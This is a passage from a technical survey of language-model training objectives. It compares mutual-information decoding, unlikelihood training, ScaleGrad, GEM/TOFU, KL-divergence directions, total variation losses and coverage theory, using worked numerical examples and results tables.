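Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the reply regardless of the input, and $\lambda$ sets how much of its logarithm to subtract. By Bayes' rule, the score also equals $(1-\lambda)\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\log p(x\mid y)$, apart from a term that is the same for all replies, so a reply also scores higher if it makes the input easier to guess. Li and colleagues used this score only for decoding and trained their networks by ordinary maximum likelihood.

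The table applies the score to three replies to "How old are you?" The 0.45% is the share of "I don't know" in their film subtitles, and the other probabilities are invented.

| Reply | $p(y\mid x)$ | $p(y)$ | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know | 3% | 0.45% | −3.51 | −0.80 | 1.90 |
| Twenty-five | 0.97% | 0.001% | −4.64 | 1.12 | 6.88 |
| Twenty-five of of | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | −13.82 | 0.00 | 13.82 |

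The specific reply scores higher than the generic one once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.18. Above 0.57, the garbled reply scores highest because people almost never say it. Li and colleagues also got ungrammatical outputs like this. To avoid them, they either subtracted $\log p(y)$ only for the first few words or reranked replies from beam search with the second form of the score. Mutual information improved BLEU on both film subtitles and Twitter conversations, and human ratings on a sample of the Twitter conversations.

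*Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) points out that the second form requires another network to predict the input from the reply, and that it helps only if beam search proposes varied candidates.

Inverse-frequency weighting makes a similar correction during training. It multiplies the loss on each reference token by a weight $w(v)$, such as one divided by the token's overall frequency $f(v)$. If $q(v\mid c)$ is the true probability of token $v$ in context $c$, the weighted loss is lowest when

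$$p(v\mid c)\propto w(v)\,q(v\mid c)=\frac{q(v\mid c)}{f(v)}$$

The logarithm of the last expression is $\log q(v\mid c)-\log f(v)$, which is the mutual information score of a single token with $\lambda=1$. Full inverse-frequency weighting therefore has the same weakness. If "good" is also 99 times as common as "superb" in the whole corpus, the model gives each word 50% after "The food was". It also gives rare misspellings too much probability. Milder weights, such as $f(v)^{-0.5}$, correspond to a smaller $\lambda$.

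### Penalizing unwanted tokens

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced, lowers the probability of chosen tokens directly. At each position $t$, the program collects a set $C_t$ of unwanted tokens and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L_t=-\log p(x_t)-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

In the token version, $C_t$ contains every earlier token in the text except the true next token $x_t$. With $\alpha=1$, an unwanted token adds 2.30 to the loss if its probability is 90%, but only 0.01 if its probability is 1%.

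This version trains only on human text, where loops are rare. The sequence version uses the model's own output:

1. The model reads 50 tokens of human text and continues greedily for 100 tokens.
2. The program marks each generated token that belongs to a repeated phrase.
3. The loss adds $-\log(1-p)$ for each marked token, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it.

Welleck and colleagues took already trained models and trained them for just 1,500 more updates, using the sequence version for about half and the token loss for the rest. The table shows results on Wikipedia text.

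| Training | Repeated four-token runs, greedy | Repeated four-token runs, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, then sequence unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Token, then sequence unlikelihood | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The sequence version nearly eliminated repetition under beam search without raising perplexity. But it hardly changed the model's predictions on human text, where the most probable next token still repeated a recent word in 60.9% of cases, compared with 62.7% before.

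Crowdworkers compared pairs of continuations and chose the more natural one. They preferred the model with both penalties to the maximum-likelihood model in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search. They preferred the penalized model to nucleus sampling from the maximum-likelihood model in 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred the penalized model to nucleus sampling in 83% of comparisons, which was significant.

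Welleck and colleagues conclude that the likelihood loss is a primary cause of repetition. Their experiments support this only weakly, because a penalty on repetition would reduce repetition whatever its cause. The penalty also targets only the problem that the developer chose in advance. For example, it does not make "I don't know" less probable as a reply, because that phrase repeats no word.

Repetition is often legitimate, since articles keep returning to the same names and terms. Suppose an earlier word is the right continuation with probability $q$ and is the only unwanted token when it is not. The loss is then lowest when the model gives that word the probability

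$$p=\frac{q}{q+(1+\alpha)(1-q)}$$

With $\alpha=1$, a word that is right half the time gets a probability of only 33%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 82%. The token version therefore lowers the probability of legitimate repetition even if training works perfectly.

### Favoring words that are new to the text

*Straight to the Gradient* (Lin, Han and Joty, 2021) introduces ScaleGrad, which replaces the penalty with a change to the model's probabilities during training. ScaleGrad multiplies the probability of every token that has not yet appeared in the text by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, rescales all probabilities to sum to one, and computes the ordinary loss from them.

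In the earlier example, the model gave "home" a probability of 0.665, "early" 0.245 and "yesterday" 0.090 after "she left". Suppose "home" has already appeared in the text, the other two words have not, and "early" is the reference. With $\gamma=0.2$, the rescaled probability of "early" falls to 0.067, so the upward push on its logit grows from 0.755 to 0.933. The downward push on "home" grows from 0.665 to 0.908, while that on "yesterday" shrinks from 0.090 to 0.025.

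At the minimum of the loss, the rescaled probabilities match the data. The developer rescales them only during training, so when the model generates text, the odds of a new word are $1/\gamma$ times too high. With $\gamma=0.2$, an earlier word that is right half the time gets a probability of 17%, even lower than under unlikelihood training with $\alpha=1$.

Lin, Han and Joty fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with each loss and had it continue passages using greedy decoding. They used only the token-level version of unlikelihood training.

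| Training | Perplexity | Repeated word pairs | Different words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 13.24 | 50.0% | 16,830 |
| Token unlikelihood, α = 1 | 16.06 | 36.3% | 19,110 |
| ScaleGrad, γ = 0.2 | 14.20 | 21.5% | 22,250 |
| Human text (estimated) | – | 9.6% | 27,550 |

ScaleGrad reduced repetition more than unlikelihood training and raised perplexity less. Two native speakers compared continuations of 100 passages and preferred ScaleGrad to maximum likelihood in 84% of their judgments and to unlikelihood training in 70.5%.

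A simple decoding rule can have a larger effect than either loss. In an image description test, blocking repeated three-word phrases during decoding raised the maximum-likelihood model's CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human descriptions, from 10.51 to 22.77. Without blocking, ScaleGrad scored 19.42 and unlikelihood training 14.65. ScaleGrad with blocking scored 24.62, so blocking and ScaleGrad partly complement each other.

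Lin, Han and Joty also argue from the gradient of the unlikelihood loss that training can lower the probability of the reference token when an unwanted token has a probability above $1/(1+\alpha)$. The formula does not support this. Suppose the reference has a probability of 0.2, an unwanted token 0.6 and a third token 0.2. Ordinary training changes their logits by +0.8, −0.6 and −0.2 times the step size. With an unlikelihood penalty of $\alpha=1$, the changes are +1.1, −1.2 and +0.1, so the reference gains more than before. The objection relies on the size of the gradient, which grows with the reference token's probability in this case, but training follows the gradient's direction and does not minimize its size. The penalty does have a side effect, which is that the third token also gains although nothing in the text supports it.

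### Targets that accept synonyms

Cross-entropy treats "mother" as a mistake when the reference says "mom". *Beyond Tokens* tests a loss that accepts a set $T^*$ of alternatives for each noun:

$$L=-\frac{1}{|T^*|}\sum_{v\in T^*}\log p(v\mid c)$$

The alternatives are synonyms or broader terms, such as "dessert" for "cake". They come from the dictionary database WordNet or from a language model that reads the whole sentence. A second approach kept the ordinary loss and added copies of each sentence with the noun replaced.

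This loss is lowest when all the alternatives are equally probable. For "mom", "mommy" and "mother", that means a third each, even if one word suits the context better. A loss of $-\log\sum_{v\in T^*}p(v\mid c)$ would depend only on the total probability of the three, not on how it is divided. Equal division could make generic output more likely under beam search, because it splits the probability of a specific reply among more wordings. The alternatives can also change the meaning, as when the paper lists "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms of "cake".

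The researchers trained Llama-3-8B further on about 8,000 sentences from online comments, research abstracts, news abstracts or a mix of all three. After "This word has appeared in 53", the top five predictions of the ordinary model were all forms of "articles", while concept-trained models also predicted "searches", "episodes" and "cases". One of the concept-trained models had the lowest perplexity on every test set, even though the researchers measured it on the original sentences.

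The evidence from other tasks is weaker than the paper's claim that concept training consistently won on seven classification benchmarks. An ordinary baseline had the best score on one benchmark, 87.2% to 85.5%, and tied for the best on another. The comparison also favors concept training because it sets the best of 32 concept-trained models against the best of eight comparable baselines. The benchmarks do not test whether generated text becomes less generic.

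### Keeping variety during fine-tuning

Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example prompts and responses. With only one response per prompt, cross-entropy keeps pushing the reference's probability toward 1 and those of all alternatives toward 0. The GEM loss of Li, Chen and colleagues weakens this push by replacing the probabilities $p$ in the gradient with a sharpened version $p^{1/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to one, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1.

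With $\beta=0.7$, a reference token that already has a probability of 70%, with three alternatives at 10% each, gets an upward push of 0.16, compared with 0.30 under cross-entropy. The loss also pushes improbable alternatives down less than cross-entropy does. If the true probabilities are $q$, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are proportional to $q^{\beta}$. For "home", "early" and "yesterday" with true shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, this gives 45%, 31% and 24%. Samples become more varied, but greedy decoding would still choose "home" because it ranks first.

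*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proves that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy with a temperature built into the softmax. In theory, a developer could get the same result by training normally and sampling at a temperature of $1/\beta$, or about 1.43. The paper argues that the two methods differ in practice because fine-tuning stops long before it reaches the minimum.

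Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a general instruction dataset. GEM raised the entropy of the model's output from 0.42 to 0.76. The share of programming problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 75.5% to 82.5%, while the success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 33%. GEM also reduced forgetting, as the model's average score on six standard benchmarks fell by 0.3 points during fine-tuning, compared with 1.5 points for cross-entropy.

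Klypa and Cherednichenko's TOFU loss combines GEM with focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. With a common focal loss setting, a token the model gives 90% probability gets about 3% of its usual gradient, and one it gives 20% gets about 115%. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on short writing prompts. Overlap measures how similar the model's responses to the same prompt are, and another language model rated quality.

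| Fine-tuning loss | Overlap (0–100) | Quality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 28.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 25.9 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 20.9 | 4.0 |

Variety alone is easy to achieve. An earlier loss, λ-PR, reduced the overlap to 2.8 in the same test, but quality fell to 2.1.

On math problems, TOFU made it more likely that at least one of several attempts was correct, but it often lowered the average success rate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on grade-school problems, the rate of getting at least one correct answer rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, while the average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe the average success rates as unchanged or slightly lower, which understates this drop.

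One reason for such losses is that many steps in a solution allow no variety. A rectangle with sides of 5 and 3 has an area of 15, and any other answer is wrong. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) therefore encourages variety only where the model is uncertain. At these positions, it adds $(p-\tfrac12)^2$ to the cross-entropy, where $p$ is the probability of the reference token, and it leaves the loss unchanged elsewhere. The added term pulls $p$ toward 50%. In the paper's best setting, it applies to the 30% of positions where the two most probable tokens have the smallest combined probability.

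They fine-tuned two models and then trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers among the model's own attempts. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. It includes DFT, a loss that weights tokens by the model's confidence. DFT produced less varied text than cross-entropy.

| Fine-tuning loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after |
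|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3% | 56.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| GEM | 40.9% | 55.5% | 20.6% | 32.7% |
| DFT | 54.2% | 55.4% | 25.4% | 31.0% |
| SED-SFT | 42.3% | 57.2% | 22.0% | 37.7% |

DFT was best before reinforcement learning but had the lowest accuracy afterward, which suggests that variety matters for the later stage. GEM did worse than cross-entropy at both stages, so variety is not enough on its own. The advantage of SED-SFT is also sensitive to the share of positions that get the extra term. For the Llama model, using 20% or 50% of positions instead of 30% reduced the gain over cross-entropy from 2.1 points to less than 0.1.

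*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that rewarding entropy at every token made the model's predictions less certain but did not raise the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts.

### Correcting the frequency of facts

Liu and colleagues tried to correct errors like the one about brand B's shoes, where common facts crowd out rare ones. Asked what Yungay is the capital of, a model ranked the correct answer 29th among the 50 candidates from beam search. Their method, PretrainRL, lowers the probability of popular wrong answers while training on the right ones:

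1. Beam search collects the model's answers to a sample of questions of each type.
2. The 20 most frequent answers for each type form a pool, from which the program draws five wrong answers per question.
3. Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. It adds the ordinary cross-entropy on the right answer.

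Despite its name, PretrainRL continues training finished base models. The table shows accuracy on PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known people and places.

| Further training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| Cross-entropy only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Both | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

DPO alone made all three models worse. Liu and colleagues explain that when the right answer has a very low probability, DPO mostly lowers the wrong answer's probability further instead of raising the right answer's. For the two Qwen models, ordinary training on the right answers produced about 70% of the total gain. The Llama model improved only with both losses.

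The training facts and the test questions both came from PopQA, so these scores mainly measure how well the models memorized those facts. They do not show that a model trained this way would confuse other rare facts less often. The 4-billion-parameter model also lost some general ability. Its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%.

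## Replacing the likelihood with another measure of distance

Maximum-likelihood training minimizes the forward KL divergence between data and model. If a model can match the data exactly, other common measures of distance lead to the same result, because they too are zero only for a perfect match. Real models never match exactly, so the choice of measure affects which errors remain.

### The two directions of the KL divergence

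Write $p$ for the data distribution and $q$ for the model. The two directions are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\quad\text{(forward)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\quad\text{(reverse)}$$

The forward divergence averages over the data, so it grows without limit as the model's probability for a text that people write approaches zero. A text that people never write adds nothing to the sum, so giving it probability raises the divergence only by taking that probability away from real text. The reverse divergence averages over the model's own output, so a text the model never produces adds nothing, and a text it produces but people almost never write adds a large amount.

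Suppose a model is correct except that it gives 10% of its probability to garbled text, which makes up one millionth of the data. The forward divergence is 0.11 nats and the reverse divergence is 1.06. If the model instead gives a probability of one millionth to a kind of text that makes up 10% of the data, the forward divergence is 1.06 nats and the reverse divergence is 0.11.

### A model that cannot fit two groups of outputs

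Suppose people start their sentences in only eight ways. "He is", "he was", "she is" and "she was" each have a probability of 15%, and "we are", "we were", "they are" and "they were" each have 10%. The model samples the two words independently, so it cannot make the verb agree with the pronoun.

The forward divergence is lowest when the model matches the word frequencies at each position, so that the pronoun and the verb are each singular 60% of the time. The two agree in only 52% of outputs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and the rest are strings like "he are". The reverse divergence is infinite if the model ever produces such a string. To avoid them all, the model has to produce only singular or only plural sentences, and the reverse divergence is lower if it keeps the singular ones, which are more common.

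| Distribution | Singular | Plural | Ungrammatical | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Model with the lowest forward KL | 36% | 16% | 48% | 0.67 | infinite |
| Model with the lowest reverse KL | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 0.51 |

Spreading probability over bad text explains poor samples, but not a generic mode. The forward model's four most probable outputs are the singular openings, with 9% each, while each ungrammatical string has 6%. Choosing the most probable output would therefore always give a correct opening, but sampling gives an error almost half the time. In the earlier example with 100 specific replies, the samples were fine but the mode was dull. The reverse divergence does not solve that problem, because a model that matches the data perfectly still has the same dull mode, and a model that can't fit everything may keep the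 common reply and drop rare ones.

An ordinary language model would learn this agreement easily because it chooses the verb after the pronoun. But it may lack the capacity to fit subtler regularities, and the same trade-off then applies.

### The case against likelihood for realistic samples

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, argues that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective when the only goal is to produce natural-looking samples. People judge such a model by looking at its output, without comparing it to a reference. Huszár assumes that a sample looks worse the more it surprises the reader, and that the reader has an accurate sense of how probable each text is. The average surprise is then

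$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x)$$

A model could minimize the average surprise by always producing the most probable text. To preserve variety, Huszár also rewards the entropy of the model's output. Subtracting this entropy from the average surprise gives the reverse KL divergence.

The first assumption is doubtful for text. Readers may well prefer a surprising sentence, like the earlier one about the girl who takes the yacht to school. The argument works better for errors such as "he are", which are both improbable and bad.

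Huszár does not propose training on the reverse divergence directly, because doing so requires knowing $p(x)$ for every text the model produces, but a training set contains only a sample of human texts. If every text outside the set is assigned zero probability, any model that produces a new text has an infinite loss. Huszár rejects scheduled sampling, a method that mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefixes.

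### Adversarial training

Adversarial training offers a way around the unknown $p(x)$. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish human from generated samples, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator takes for human. In theory, this approximately minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with a mixture of the two. Huszár generalizes it to

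$$\mathrm{JS}_\pi=\pi\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\pi p+(1-\pi)q$$

The usual version has $\pi=\tfrac12$. When $\pi$ is close to 0, minimizing $\mathrm{JS}_\pi$ has the same effect as minimizing the forward KL divergence, and when $\pi$ is close to 1, the same effect as minimizing the reverse. In practice, a developer would change $\pi$ by changing the share of human samples that the discriminator sees. (Huszár describes a small $\pi$ as meaning more human samples, but in the formula it means fewer.)

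With $\pi=\tfrac12$, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so the penalty for dropping part of the data is limited. In the pronoun example, the divergence is 0.21 nats for the model that produces ungrammatical strings and 0.16 nats for the one that drops the plurals.

Huszár's argument for adversarial training was theoretical, and the evidence that it produces appealing samples came from images. Text is harder because choosing a token is a discrete step, so the generator can't get a gradient directly from the discriminator's output. Researchers usually used reinforcement learning to get around this.

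Adversarial text generators lost their apparent advantage when *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) compared them with likelihood models across a range of sampling temperatures. A generator can improve the quality of its samples by giving up diversity, and a developer can make the same trade with a likelihood model by lowering its sampling temperature. Across the range of temperatures, the likelihood models did better on quality and diversity together. Much of the apparent benefit of the adversarial objective was therefore available by adjusting the temperature at decoding.

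### Total variation and mixed objectives

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|$$

If a score between 0 and 1 measures the quality of each text, the model's average score can fall below the human average by at most the total variation distance, and for some score it falls short by exactly that much. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block et al., 2025) uses this fact to connect distances between distributions with performance on an unknown task. In the pronoun example, the forward model has a distance of 0.48, which is its shortfall on a score for grammar. The model without plurals has a distance of 0.40, which is its shortfall on a score that rewards plurals.

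Total variation is also robust to bad data. If 1% of the training texts are garbled, a model that matches the other 99% exactly has a total variation distance of 0.01 from the data, while its forward KL divergence could be infinite.

Again, $p$ is unknown, and the training data provides only one reference token $y$ at each position. The total variation distance between that single token and the model's prediction is $1-q(y)$. Minimizing the average of this loss over many references does not recover the true distribution. In the earlier "she left" example, a model with the true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% has an average loss of 0.62, while one that always predicts "home" has a lower average loss of 0.50.

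The TaiLr loss, which Ji, Ke and colleagues proposed in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023), is a compromise. It multiplies the ordinary token loss by a weight

$$w=\frac{q(y)}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,q(y)}$$

that training treats as a constant. With $\gamma=0$ this is maximum likelihood, and with $\gamma=1$ it has the same gradient as $1-q(y)$. With $\gamma=0.1$, a reference token that the model gives 50% keeps 91% of its usual weight, and one that it gives 0.1% keeps only 1%. This protects the model from garbled text, but the weight cannot distinguish a typing error from a rare and apt word. Ji and colleagues report better text on several generation tasks without a loss of diversity.

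MixCE, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), combines the forward cross-entropy with Huszár's average surprise:

$$L=-\eta\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)-(1-\eta)\sum_x q(x)\log p(x)$$

The second term depends on the unknown $p$, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it, which gives a loss of $-\eta\log q(y)-(1-\eta)\,q(y)$ on each reference token. With $\eta=0.5$, this loss is lowest when the model gives "home", "early" and "yesterday" probabilities of about 56%, 27% and 17%, rather than 50%, 30% and 20%. They found that their models wrote better text under plain sampling. A lower temperature would also sharpen the output, so the fair baseline, as in the adversarial comparison, is a likelihood model with a tuned temperature.

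### Losses that sharpen the distribution on purpose

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond MLE*, make sharpening the goal. In translation and summarization, they argue, users want the most appropriate output and have no use for the full range of possible ones. They study losses of the form

$$L_f=-\sum_x p(x)\,f(q(x))$$

where $f$ is any increasing, differentiable function and $x$ is a whole output. Maximum likelihood is the case $f=\log$. The logarithm is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, so each further increase in an output's probability brings a smaller benefit. This is why the model spreads its probability. If $f$ is convex instead, Shao and colleagues prove that the optimal model gives all its probability to the most common output. Greedy decoding would then find the mode without any search.

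A convex loss is nearly useless at the start of training. The gradient for an output is proportional to $q(x)f'(q(x))$. With the logarithm, $f'(q)=1/q$ and the two factors cancel. With a convex function, $f'$ stays bounded as $q$ approaches zero, so the gradient shrinks along with $q(x)$. For an output of 20 tokens with a probability of 50% each, $q(x)$ is about one in a million. Shao and colleagues therefore train with maximum likelihood first, and then switch to a loss that is less concave than the logarithm but not convex:

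$$f(q(x))=q(x)^{k/T}$$

Here $T$ is the output length and $k$ controls the sharpening. The gradient of the new loss is the gradient of the log loss multiplied by a weight proportional to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, raised to the power $k$. A reference with a geometric mean of 60% gets twice the weight of one with 30% when $k=1$, and 256 times the weight when $k=8$.

The table shows BLEU scores for English–German translation. The last two systems are instruction-tuned language models tested on different sentences, so scores can be compared only within a row.

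| System | Maximum likelihood | With the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, greedy | 26.48 | 26.92 |
| Transformer, beam width 5 | 27.57 | 27.78 |
| CTC, all words at once | 16.98 | 23.34 |
| CMLM, all words at once | 11.22 | 20.45 |
| LLaMA-7B | 25.42 | 27.57 |
| LLaMA-13B | 29.35 | 28.75 |

The largest gains are in systems that predict all words at once to save time. Like the pronoun model, they choose each word independently of the others, so maximum-likelihood training makes them mix parts of different translations. A stronger preference for one translation makes the output more fluent. For CMLM, the perplexity of the translations under a separate language model fell from 939 at $k=1$ to 214 at $k=5$ and then stopped improving.

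For the ordinary Transformer, the gap between greedy decoding and beam search narrowed from 1.09 to 0.86 points, which fits the theory. The gains are small, perhaps because the distribution that minimizes the loss is only slightly sharper than $p$. Among outputs of equal length, the loss is lowest when $q$ is proportional to $p^{1/(1-k/T)}$, as long as $k$ is less than $T$. For 20 tokens and $k=1$, the exponent is about 1.05, so an output 100 times as probable as another under $p$ is 127 times as probable under the optimal $q$. The larger gains for LLaMA-7B, which averaged 1.8 points over four translation directions, may therefore come less from the shape of the optimum than from giving less weight to references to which the model assigns low probability.

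Sharpening would make generic replies more common in conversation. In the 100-replies example, an exponent of 2 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, and a convex loss raises the share of "I don't know" to 100%. Shao and colleagues recommend their losses only for tasks with a narrow range of good answers.

### Why the log loss recovers the data

The log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. This is because the expected loss exceeds its minimum by the forward KL divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The loss $1-q(y)$ is not proper, because a model that always predicts "home", the most likely outcome, has a lower expected loss than one that gives the true probabilities.

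Among the losses $L_f$, only the logarithmic loss has this property when there are more than two possible outputs. At a minimum where every output has nonzero probability, $p(x)f'(q(x))$ must be the same for all outputs, since otherwise moving probability from one output to another would lower the loss. For $q=p$ to satisfy this for any data distribution, $f'(p)$ must be proportional to $1/p$, which makes $f$ a logarithm. Any other choice gives a model that differs from the data even with unlimited text and capacity.

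The log loss can also be computed without generating text, unlike the losses in adversarial training and other methods that estimate the reverse divergence from the model's output. Minimizing the forward divergence keeps rare outputs available, which is useful when the model is only the first stage of development.

### Coverage

Many developers have a model generate several answers and keep the best one, or train it further with reinforcement learning. Both methods can make use of a good answer with a probability of 1%, but not one with a probability of zero, because the model never generates it. Suppose a user of the pronoun model needs a plural opening and can check the output. The forward model produces a correct one 16% of the time, so there is a 97% chance that 20 samples include at least one. The model with the lowest reverse divergence never produces one.

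Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this property with the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(p\,\|\,q)=\Pr_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

This is the share of responses in the data whose probability under the model is at most $1/N$ of what it should be, averaged over prompts $x$. Lower values are better. For $N=3$, it is 0% for the forward pronoun model, whose worst ratio is 2.5, and 40% for the model without plurals.

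Chen and colleagues prove that coverage is closely tied to the performance of best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the model covers the responses of some good reference policy at level $M$, somewhat more than $M$ samples are enough to come close to that policy's reward. Conversely, for every model and every $N$, there is some reward on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. Poor coverage therefore guarantees failure on some task, though not on every task. Chen and colleagues say that the minimum requirements for reinforcement learning are still unclear.

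A low KL divergence guarantees good coverage, but the guarantee is weak for long texts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\log(N/e)}$$

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 10% would then require an $N$ of about $e^{101}$ samples, more than anyone could draw.

Their main theorem shows that maximum-likelihood training can do much better than this. It assumes that the class of available models contains the true distribution. For $n$ training examples and $N\ge 8$, the model $\hat q$ with the highest likelihood satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

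$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(p\,\|\,\hat q)\lesssim\frac{1}{\log N}\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\log\mathcal N(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\}+\frac{\log\mathcal N(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$, a measure of the class's richness, is the number of distributions needed to approximate every model in the class to within $\varepsilon$ in log-probability on every output, and $c$ is a constant. Text length does not appear explicitly in the formula, but $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ can depend on it.

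The proof relies on how heavily the log loss penalizes low probabilities. A model that gives a training example only a thousandth of its true probability loses 6.9 nats on it compared with the true distribution. If this happened often, the true distribution would have a higher likelihood, and training would have selected it instead. The infinite penalty for a missing output can also overstate the error. Suppose people give a certain reply once in 10,000 conversations, and it does not appear among 5,000 training examples. A model that estimates probabilities only by counting replies gives it zero probability, so the model's KL divergence is infinite, even though the missing reply accounts for only 0.01% of replies.

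The theorem concerns the model with the highest likelihood, not the one that training finds. For simple linear models, Chen and colleagues show that a single pass of ordinary gradient descent can give coverage that worsens with text length. Normalizing the size of each gradient step removes this dependence.

The assumption that some available model is exactly right is the more serious limitation. When it fails, maximum likelihood can choose the model with worse coverage. Chen and colleagues give an example with two models. The first is slightly wrong on common prompts but covers everything, while the second is exactly right on common prompts but gives almost no probability to a valid answer to a rare one. The second has the higher likelihood with probability at least one quarter, however large the training set.

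They saw a similar effect when they trained small Transformers to find paths through two kinds of graph, one more common in the data than the other. The models could not fit both kinds perfectly. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage was best partway through and then got worse, as the models improved on the common kind and declined on the rare one. For large $N$, coverage predicted the success of best-of-N sampling better than the KL divergence did.

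Developers can respond to this without changing the loss. Chen and colleagues compare each saved version of a model with every other version and count the training examples to which the other version gives at least $N$ times as much probability. They keep the version whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, this method selected better versions for best-of-N sampling than choosing the lowest KL divergence did.

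### Long texts when no available model is right

Rohatgi and colleagues study how much damage the log loss can do when no model in the class is right. They measure error with the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D_H^2(p,q)=\sum_x\left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2$$

This distance, unlike the KL divergence, is never infinite. If the model class contains the true distribution, the error of the maximum-likelihood model shrinks as the data grow, at a rate that does not depend on text length, which agrees with the coverage theorem. If the class does not contain the true distribution, the error can be many times that of the best model in the class, and this factor grows with text length.

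Their proof uses a choice between two models, adapted here with specific numbers. Suppose 0.1% of prompts are of a rare type and 23% are of a common type.

- Model A is right on everything except the rare prompts, where it gives each correct token a probability of only 10%.
- Model B is right on the rare prompts, but on the common type it gets the first token wrong 20% of the time.

Both models are right on all other prompts. Model A produces a wrong text for about 0.1% of all prompts and Model B for 4.6%, so nearly everyone would choose Model A, but the comparison is different under log loss.

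| Model | Wrong texts | Average loss, 10 tokens | Average loss, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.023 | 0.230 |
| B | 4.6% | 0.051 | 0.051 |

Model A's loss on a rare prompt grows with every token, even though a text counts as wrong only once. Maximum likelihood therefore selects Model B for texts of 23 tokens or more. The cause is again the forward divergence's unlimited penalty, which here leads to more bad samples.

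Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for texts of $H$ tokens, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood model's error is at most about $H\log W/\delta$ times that of the best available model, plus terms that vanish as the data grow. $W$ is the largest factor by which a true next-token probability can exceed the model's. Examples like the one above show that the dependence on $H\log W$ is unavoidable for the log loss, even with unlimited data. If the models can give true tokens arbitrarily small probabilities, $H\log W$ has no upper limit.

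Other losses on single tokens do not avoid the problem entirely. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which every method that fits the steps one after another has an expected error at least proportional to $H$ times the best possible, even if the method is given the true distribution at each step. They note, however, that the best possible error in this case is only $2^{-H}$. For 20 tokens that is about one in a million, so the multiplied error is still tiny. The proof also assumes separate parameters for every position, whereas a Transformer shares parameters across positions.

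The ρ-estimator compares pairs of models on whole texts, using a function of their probability ratio that lies between −1 and 1. This limits the influence of any single badly predicted text, and in the example the method selects Model A. The estimator's error is at most a constant multiple of the best model's, and the constant does not grow with text length. But the method has to search for the model that does best in its worst comparison with another model, which is impractical for large networks.

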